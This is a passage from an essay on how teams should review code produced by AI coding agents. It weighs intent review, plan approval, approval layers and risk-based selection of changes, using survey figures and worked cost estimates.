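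An intent reviewer could also write down what they expect before they see the output. For the memes page, that might be "a visitor can go straight to page three". This guards against mistaking the code's purpose for the requester's, as agents tended to do when they wrote checks while looking at faulty code. But the reviewer has to do it for every request, including the large majority that turn out fine. Expectations can also be too specific. A reviewer who wrote down "numbered buttons" might reject good "next" and "previous" links.

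The requester can also approve a plan before the agent starts work. If reading a plan takes two minutes, 5% of tasks contain a misreading, and the requester spots half of them, catching one takes an average of 40 plans and 80 minutes of reading. That is too long for a page the agent can rebuild in ten minutes, but worthwhile for a database migration that would take days to reverse. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive, but that this no longer happens. Plan approval would restore some of that filtering. But it can't ensure that the agent follows the plan, and a plan that just says "add pagination" repeats the ambiguity in the request.

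Having people check intent and machines check quality makes some sense, because people can ask each other what they meant, and general standards for code are the same on every project. People also then spend their limited time where machines have the least information. But a person who didn't make the request may know no more about it than the machine does, so the requester should check intent where possible. And finding some problems, such as the missing rule about who may delete whose data, takes both knowledge of the organisation and a close reading of the code. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system, and reading less code is unlikely to improve that.

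### Review the intent, or remove a layer?

Several writers on AI coding want human reviewers to concentrate on intent anyway. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) describes the developer's job as moving from line-by-line review to validating intent. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, proposes that authors show a change works, using evidence such as tests and manual checks, so that reviewers can consider risk, intent and accountability. Their case is strongest where reviewers have already stopped reading the code properly, since a real check on intent would then replace a review that had become nominal.

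apenwarr, who runs the networking company Tailscale, argues that each layer of approval makes a process ten times slower. A 30-minute bug fix takes five hours once a colleague has to review it, and about a week if a team of architects must first approve the design. Nearly all of the added time is waiting, so a faster coding agent barely helps. apenwarr admits that this is a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. The Harvard figures can't confirm it, because they show what happens when more code passes through an existing layer, not what happens when a company adds one.

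apenwarr doesn't think teams can simply stop reviewing. The proposal is to remove the cause of each kind of mistake until nobody needs to check for it, as automatic formatting tools did for arguments about spacing. The nearest equivalent for intent would be an agent that reliably asks about ambiguous requests. That could prevent many misreadings, but formatting rules are the same for every change, whereas people mean different things by "paginate" and sometimes haven't decided.

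The two positions conflict mainly when intent review is an extra layer. If people check intent instead of reading the code, the number of review layers stays the same, but the team loses a way to learn the code. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the Harvard data, and Osmani points out that teams used to learn how their systems fitted together by reading each other's changes. A team that stops reading code may save time for a year or two and then find that nobody knows it well enough to review the difficult changes.

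Teams can avoid much of this extra work by reserving the separate review for certain changes. Osmani would base the amount of review on what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will be in use, and how many people must understand it. Gill would have an engineer who owns the area review changes to payments, permissions and database structure, and says most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship with no human review.

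Choosing which outputs to review can make a large difference. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs contain half of the 50 wrong-problem errors. With the same time requirements and detection rates as before, an intent review of those 200 breaks even if each missed error causes a loss of about 6 hours. For the other 800, the break-even loss is about 24 hours per missed error.

It is hard to know which 200 to pick, and 68% of the LeadDev respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. For intent, the request offers a clue before the agent has written any code. "Could we paginate?" is vague, but the developer will see a misreading as soon as they open the page, so it doesn't need a separate review. A request to let users delete memes is just as vague if it doesn't specify whose memes, and the mistake could stay hidden until a user deletes someone else's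 collection.
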